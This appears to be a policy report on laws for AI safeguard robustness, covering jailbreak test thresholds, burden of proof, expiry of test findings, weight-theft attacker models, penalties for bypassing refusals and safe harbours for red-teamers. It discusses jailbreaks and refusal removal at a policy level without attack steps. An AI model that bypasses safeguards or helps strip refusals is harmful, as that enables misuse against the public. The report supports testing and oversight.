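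SB 53 lets a developer satisfy its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if California has designated one. This saves paperwork but is unrelated to how well a safeguard works. The EU gives a larger benefit. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and under Article 55(2) a developer that meets a European harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity for whatever the standard covers. These provisions help a developer with its regulator but don't automatically protect it from claims by people it has injured.

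A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would rely on outside rules more directly. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer with a substantially similar safety protocol would meet one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. An agreement with a US federal agency could also suffice. The developer would qualify by accepting the rules, before anyone had tested whether its safeguards worked.

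### The federal government

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Like the later EU Code, it exempted models weaker than the best open-weight model. Operators of data centres abroad could apply for a standing authorisation if they met security conditions, including the controls of FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for ordinary cloud services. The rule therefore named a specific security level, though one not designed for AI weights. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements would have applied, the department announced that it was rescinding it.

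According to Bullock, the executive order of June 2, 2026, calls for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test the offensive cyber capabilities of frontier models before release. Such tests can show that a model needs strong safeguards, but not whether its safeguards are strong enough, and a voluntary programme can't by itself block a release. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls against Fable 5, which showed that it could stop a model without any published threshold. Bullock argues that those powers weren't designed for AI and that they gave Anthropic no due process.

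He thinks a better model is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that had not been formally introduced as of July 2026. It would turn CAISI into a regulator with $100 million a year and the power to license auditors. The auditors would regularly judge whether a developer's protections against catastrophic risk were adequate, not just whether the developer had kept its promises. The Commerce Department could also set the "minimum quality" of safety frameworks and system cards. An agency with these powers could set a robustness threshold and revise it as attacks improved, which is much harder for a legislature.

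Under the draft bill, CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but Bullock finds it unclear what would happen if the auditor judged the safeguards inadequate. He wants Congress to give explicit authority in the bill to enforce such findings, because courts have become sceptical of agencies that interpret vague powers broadly.

For three years, the draft would also override any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Its definition of development includes deciding before deployment whether a model "satisfies applicable safety or capability thresholds", so a state law that made release depend on passing a jailbreak test would be an obvious candidate for override. Bullock would accept losing the three existing state laws in exchange for strong federal ones, but he opposes the draft as written because he expects courts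 to apply the override to more than those three laws.

The table sorts these rules by what they require.

| Rule | Type of duty | Words or conditions that set the level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Take appropriate measures | "An adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code, jailbreaks and retraining | Take appropriate measures | "Sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | Voluntary |
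| EU Code, weight theft | Meet a named level, in the form of a minimum attacker | Ten professionals, several months, €1 million; also insiders | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Disclose a practice and follow it | The developer's own framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclose a practice and follow it | The developer's own framework | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclose a practice and follow it; undergo an audit | The developer's own framework; "generally accepted auditing standards" | Both duties from January 2028 |
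| California SB 813 | Undergo an audit, if the developer chooses | Standards that working groups will help identify | Selection criteria for auditors due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | None for developers' safeguards; concerns the registration of auditors | None | Signed September 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Meet a named level | FedRAMP High, for approved data centres abroad | Rescinded in 2025 |
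| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | None of the four; voluntary capability tests | None | Issued |
| Great American AI Act | Disclose a practice; undergo an audit | "Minimum quality" of documents, which the Commerce Department could define | Discussion draft in July 2026 |

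## How a legal threshold could be written

Legislators who wanted to go further than the EU Code and the state laws would have to decide how much attack a safeguard must withstand, and what follows if it passes or fails. The argument for such a rule has four premises:

1. A court or regulator can apply the line.
2. Testers can measure robustness well enough to place a system on one side of it.
3. The result stays valid while the system is in use.
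4. Passing reduces harm enough to justify the legal consequence.

A rule needs all four. American copyright law, for example, sets a threshold that judges find easy to apply, but a digital lock can meet it without stopping anyone.

### Applying the line

Wording such as "sufficiently robust" gives little help to judges, who are not security engineers. This matters most when the government wants to stop a release. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect US courts to allow a licensing scheme as an "administrative prior restraint" (a rule requiring approval before publication), but they think the verdict on any particular scheme will depend on how specific it is.

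A numerical threshold in the statute may not be enough. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An independent evaluator who identified such a threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The judge might have to decide whether a newly discovered jailbreak makes more than 50 casualties imminent, which depends on how many attackers there are and what they can do. Nobody can observe either directly.

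A narrower question would be easier for the judge. The legislature could name the harm and the attacker, and an agency could specify the test. The judge would then decide only whether the testers followed the method and whether the system passed. Courts in drink-driving cases similarly check whether the police used the breathalyser properly, without working out how drunk the driver felt. Mark and Scher warn that Congress would have to pass a law to give an agency this power, and that normal rule-making may be too slow for AI. The statute should therefore let the agency update the attacks in the test without rewriting the whole rule.

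### Measuring well enough

A developer that fails a jailbreak test can always dispute the result, because it depends on the testers' skill, their access and the grader. No test can include attacks that haven't been invented yet.

A law can set a threshold without requiring a precise score. Suppose the limit is a 1% success rate, and testers run 1,000 independent attacks of a specified kind. If 63 succeed, as in FAR.AI's random attacks on Grok 4.5, the system has clearly failed. If none succeed, it has clearly passed for that kind of attack. If 12 succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 2.1%, so the test is inconclusive.

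A statute with a pass mark also has to assign the burden of proof, because the outcome depends on it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would require government approval before a company deploys certain advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. If such an approval system used the 1% line, a developer with 12 successes would probably be refused, because it couldn't show that its model was below the line. Under a system like the one in Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that the model was above the line, so the same evidence would probably leave the model on the market.

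This reply doesn't work for theft by the most capable states, because private testers can't imitate them. Against such theft, a law could at most require defences that experts think would help.

### Keeping the result current

A test result can become outdated within days. A developer may change its classifiers, as OpenAI did after AISI tested GPT-5.5, or someone may publish a new jailbreak. Suppose serious new jailbreaks for a model appear at random, once every six months on average. The chance that none has appeared t months after a test is

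e^(−t/6),

which is about 61% after three months and 37% after six. To keep it above 90%, testers would have to repeat the test every 19 days.

A finding that a model's safeguards are strong enough should expire on a fixed date. It should end earlier, and the model should be retested, if the model or its safeguards change, a working jailbreak becomes public, or the developer decides to publish the weights. The finding should name the exact version that passed, because a result for a hosted model is weak evidence about the same model once people can download it.

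Section 1201 exemptions show what can go wrong with a fixed expiry date. They last three years unless somebody petitions to renew them. In 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended renewing every exemption for which it had received a petition, but nobody had asked to renew one that helped people with physical disabilities use alternative controllers for video games. Keeping a useful permission depended on someone remembering to file. Expiry by default makes more sense for a finding that a safeguard is strong enough, because the developer benefits from the finding and can pay for the next test. Three years would be much too long, though, because in the example above the chance of going that long without a serious new jailbreak is about 0.25%.

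The law also has to cover harm that occurs between tests. If a developer retroactively lost its legal defence whenever a safeguard later failed, the finding would give it very little protection. It would be fairer to end the defence once the developer knows about a serious bypass and has had a reasonable time to fix it.

Applying that rule requires good records. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws make developers report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Without logs and a copy of the system, a court may be unable to tell whether the version that failed was the one that passed. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require companies to preserve model weights and telemetry after certain incidents, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*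 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu).

### Whether passing prevents harm

Even an accurate, up-to-date test could do little good if attackers move to another model, or if developers stop improving their safeguards once they pass. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute raised the second concern about the AI Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He expects companies to aim for the minimum, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety" in place of competition. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) is more suspicious of companies, warning that they can use evaluations and alignment techniques to influence what regulators pay attention to.

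The risk Thierer describes is real, but competition hasn't brought every company up to a decent level. Google and xAI, for example, hadn't extended their biology filters to explosives or hacking. A legal minimum would help most with gaps like these. Whether better companies would then relax depends partly on what they gain by passing. If passing only spares a company a fine, it can still be sued, so it has a reason to do better than the minimum. It would lose much of that reason if passing also made it immune from lawsuits.

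Applying the minimum to every sufficiently capable model would leave attackers fewer weakly protected models to switch to, as long as the rule doesn't let one company's weak safeguards excuse another's. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, excludes from its definition of risk any information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", so a developer couldn't defend dangerous answers by showing that another model, such as Grok, gives them too.

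### Six candidate rules

The table applies six possible rules to four cases. The analysis is this report's own, and the dollar figures are examples. In the third case, a hospital runs a model on its own server, and a chip in the server holds the key to the encrypted weights. In the fourth, the developer has protected its weights well enough to stop large criminal groups, but a top intelligence agency steals them.

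| Rule: the protection is adequate if... | Open-weight model with refusal training only | Hosted model with one narrow jailbreak | Encrypted weights on a customer's device | Well-guarded weights stolen by a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It requires a key or process in ordinary use | Fails | The refusals fail, but the login passes | Passes, however weak the cipher | Passes |
| It resists a list of known attacks | Fails | Passes until the jailbreak is on the list | Passes unless a listed attack extracts the key | Probably passes, since the list can't include secret methods |
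| Breaking it costs at least $10,000 | Fails | Depends on whether a narrow bypass counts as breaking it | Depends on the chip | Passes |
| It stops ten professionals with $1 million | Fails | Depends on whether a narrow bypass counts | Probably fails, because the attackers can get at the hardware | Passes, because the thief was stronger |
| An auditor finds that the developer followed its process | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass |
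| The developer repairs bypasses above a stated severity | Fails if the bypass is severe, because nobody can recall the copies | Passes if the severity is low or the developer fixes it | Passes if the developer can update the device | Fails for the stolen copy, though the developer can close the hole |

Several results for the hosted model depend on the definition of a break. A legislature could define a break by what the attacker gains, as the severity scales do. This would avoid failing every current system while still counting a narrow but very dangerous jailbreak.

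The device case shows a weakness in the minimum-cost rule, which is that only one customer has to extract the weights for everyone to get them. Suppose extracting the key from the hospital's server costs $50,000, which is enough for the safeguard to pass. If the thief then posts the decrypted weights and 1,000 people download them, the average cost falls to $50 per download, and the people downloading them pay nothing. A cost threshold for weights therefore has to be high enough to deter the most determined customer.

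In the fourth case, the theft doesn't prove that the developer broke a rule based on a weaker attacker. If the law only required the developer to stop criminals, it would be harsh to fine it for failing to stop an intelligence agency with a billion-dollar budget. But the thief still has the weights, whatever a court decides about the developer.

All four cases can pass an audit, so an audit is a poor rule on its own. It is more useful alongside a rule that names an attacker, because auditors can review defences against states that private testers can't realistically attack. For hosted models, the law could combine a list of known attacks, which sets a minimum on the day of release, with a duty to repair severe bypasses that people discover later. An open-weight model protected only by refusal training can pass an audit, but it fails the rules based on known attacks, cost and a named attacker.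 The law would have to consider how dangerous such a model is after an attacker has removed its refusals.

### Why the level depends on the consequence

Let q be the probability, given the evidence, that a safeguard is adequate. Let G be the cost of wrongly treating it as adequate and R the cost of wrongly treating it as inadequate. The law should treat the safeguard as adequate when

(1 − q) × G < q × R, or q > G/(G + R).

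If wrongly approving a safeguard is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, approval requires a probability just over 50% that the safeguard is strong enough. If wrongly approving it is 99 times worse, the probability must be above 99%.

G can be low when the law punishes someone for bypassing a safeguard. If the offence requires an intention to cause serious harm, the worst result of protecting a weak safeguard is that someone who tried to hurt people is punished for bypassing it. The law could simply require that the person knew about the safeguard and deliberately bypassed it. Copying section 1201 wouldn't achieve this, because its definition probably doesn't cover refusals.

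Duties on developers need to require a higher level of robustness, because a duty that every existing safeguard already meets changes nothing. The level must also be achievable. Several developers already block common jailbreaks, but none can promise that experts will never find a jailbreak.

A defence against lawsuits should be harder to qualify for than a duty is to meet, because wrongly granting it leaves injured people without compensation. It should also cover only the kind of attack that the developer tested against, so passing a jailbreak test shouldn't protect a developer after criminals steal its weights. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* would set a much easier condition. It would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that the developer didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The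 Senate referred the bill to a committee in February 2026. The bill's summary doesn't require the safeguards to work, so a developer could apparently qualify even if its model's refusals were easy to remove.

Other proposals don't require a safeguard. From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, an advocacy piece, proposes a rebuttable presumption that users, not developers, are responsible for misuse. Weak safeguards may also help a developer in criminal law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that after a jailbreak, the developer could point to its safeguards to show that it never intended the crime. That argument is reasonable when intent is at issue, but it is a poor answer to a claim of negligence, which depends on whether the developer took enough care.

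Permission to release a model that would be very dangerous without its safeguards needs the highest threshold, since a mistake could kill many people. Mark and Scher draw on aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear licensing, and want developers to make a safety case before development begins. Refusing permission also does harm if the model would help defenders fix software or help researchers find treatments. In that case, R goes up and the required probability comes down. A harmless model shouldn't need a robustness test.

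### Penalties for bypassing or removing safeguards

No prominent US proposal seems to make bypassing an AI safeguard an offence in itself. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that on September 30, 2026, several senators called for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and users of advanced models. But that liability would cover misusing a model, whether or not the user had to bypass a safeguard.

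California's AI Transparency Act concerns hidden labels in AI-generated content. Henderson and Lemley explain that under the Act, a company that licenses its system to others must forbid them to remove the labelling function. If the company learns that a licensee has removed it, the company has 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A legislature could write a similar rule for refusals. It would work best against businesses that want to stay on good terms with the developer, and hardly at all against an anonymous person with a downloaded copy.

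The main argument for penalties is that they can deter some of the people technology won't stop, just as burglary law discourages people from climbing through breakable windows. Some misuse is also very hard to block technically, such as Henderson and Lemley's example of a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one. A bypass offence could let the police act earlier, when someone has extracted instructions for a weapon but hasn't started building it. It could also cover people who supply bypass tools to thousands of others without committing any further crime themselves.

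Opponents can reply that most of the people worth punishing are already breaking another law. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a user who jailbreaks a model to commit a crime is a straightforward case because that user is liable for the crime itself. San Francisco's city attorney sued website operators over fake intimate images made with modified open models, targeting the harmful use rather than the modification. According to Gomes, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive also applies to businesses that deploy modified models. A separate offence would add most when someone has bypassed a safeguard but hasn't yet harmed anyone, though in those cases it is also hardest to tell a criminal from a curious user.

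A broad offence would also give developers a way to avoid improving their safeguards. A company with weak refusals could threaten the people who demonstrate the weakness, and its customers might never find out about it. Some people remove refusals for good reasons, such as testing other models, and others damage them by accident while fine-tuning. These are reasons to restrict harmful uses directly, as Henderson and Lemley prefer.

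Opponents of a general ban have the better case. An offence would avoid most of their objections if it covered only people who bypass a safeguard, or supply a tool for doing so, intending to cause serious harm. It would probably deter few would-be mass murderers, who already face the heaviest penalties, but it might deter someone who sells jailbreaks to criminals, if prosecutors could prove that the seller knew what the customers wanted to do.

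### Safe harbours for good-faith testers

An intent requirement protects honest researchers only at the end of a case, when they may already have paid for a lawyer and lost their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes two commitments for AI companies. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits if the researchers followed the company's disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would keep the company from suspending these researchers' accounts.

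Longpre and colleagues take their definition of good faith from a 2022 policy in which the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for genuine security research. The researcher must be trying only to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the findings mainly to improve safety. Their version extends this from security flaws to any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids.

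Account suspensions may be the bigger problem in practice. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's co-authors, helped investigate whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures. The U.S. Copyright Office recounts that Midjourney banned him, then banned two more accounts he opened to finish the project, and kept his subscription fees. Another team left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak study partly because repeated failed attempts led to suspensions. Immunity from lawsuits wouldn't have prevented these suspensions. Longpre and colleagues also report, from informal discussions among researchers, that some study less important risks because they are unsure how companies will react.

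Criminals could claim to be researchers. To make this harder, Longpre and colleagues suggest having universities or non-profits vet people and authorise their accounts in advance. Alternatively, a company could suspend accounts first but offer a transparent appeal. Vetting is safer, but it favours people with the right connections, a complaint also made about companies' existing access programmes. An appeal is open to everyone, but a project can fail while the researcher waits. The Register of Copyrights also pointed out that testing a company's servers without permission costs the company money, and the cost may not be trivial with large numbers of AI queries. A statute could cap the volume of free testing or make researchers pay normal prices.

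HackerOne introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) reports that organisations adopting the framework treat good-faith AI research as authorised. They relax some of their terms of service, promise not to sue, and support researchers if somebody else brings a claim over authorised work. The protection covers only systems the organisation owns or controls. A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model could presumably authorise tests of its chatbot, but not of the underlying model on the developer's servers.

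A company's promise also can't bind a prosecutor, and protection from the anti-hacking and copyright statutes may not be enough. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, ran into this problem when planning a study of online age checks. They had resolved the unauthorised access question, but giving the systems false data and using identity documents raised problems under fraud law. They include prompts to AI models among the ways a researcher might deceive a system. Federal wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so a charge over a role-play prompt seems far-fetched. Using false names and payment details on an account is riskier than role-play prompting. A statutory safe harbour should therefore list fraud law.

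State legislators haven't yet addressed even the related problem of protecting security researchers who use AI in their work. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the advocacy group Disclose.io, finds that none of ten frontier-AI bills has a safe harbour for them. The bills regulate developers, not researchers, but a developer that must plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks may block anyone whose requests look like an attack.

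A legislature could give developers legal benefits only if they protect testers. A developer that bans or sues good-faith researchers would lose the right to cite its safeguards as a defence. This would also make retesting more reliable, because a finding that expires when someone discovers a new jailbreak is only useful if people are free to look for one and report it.
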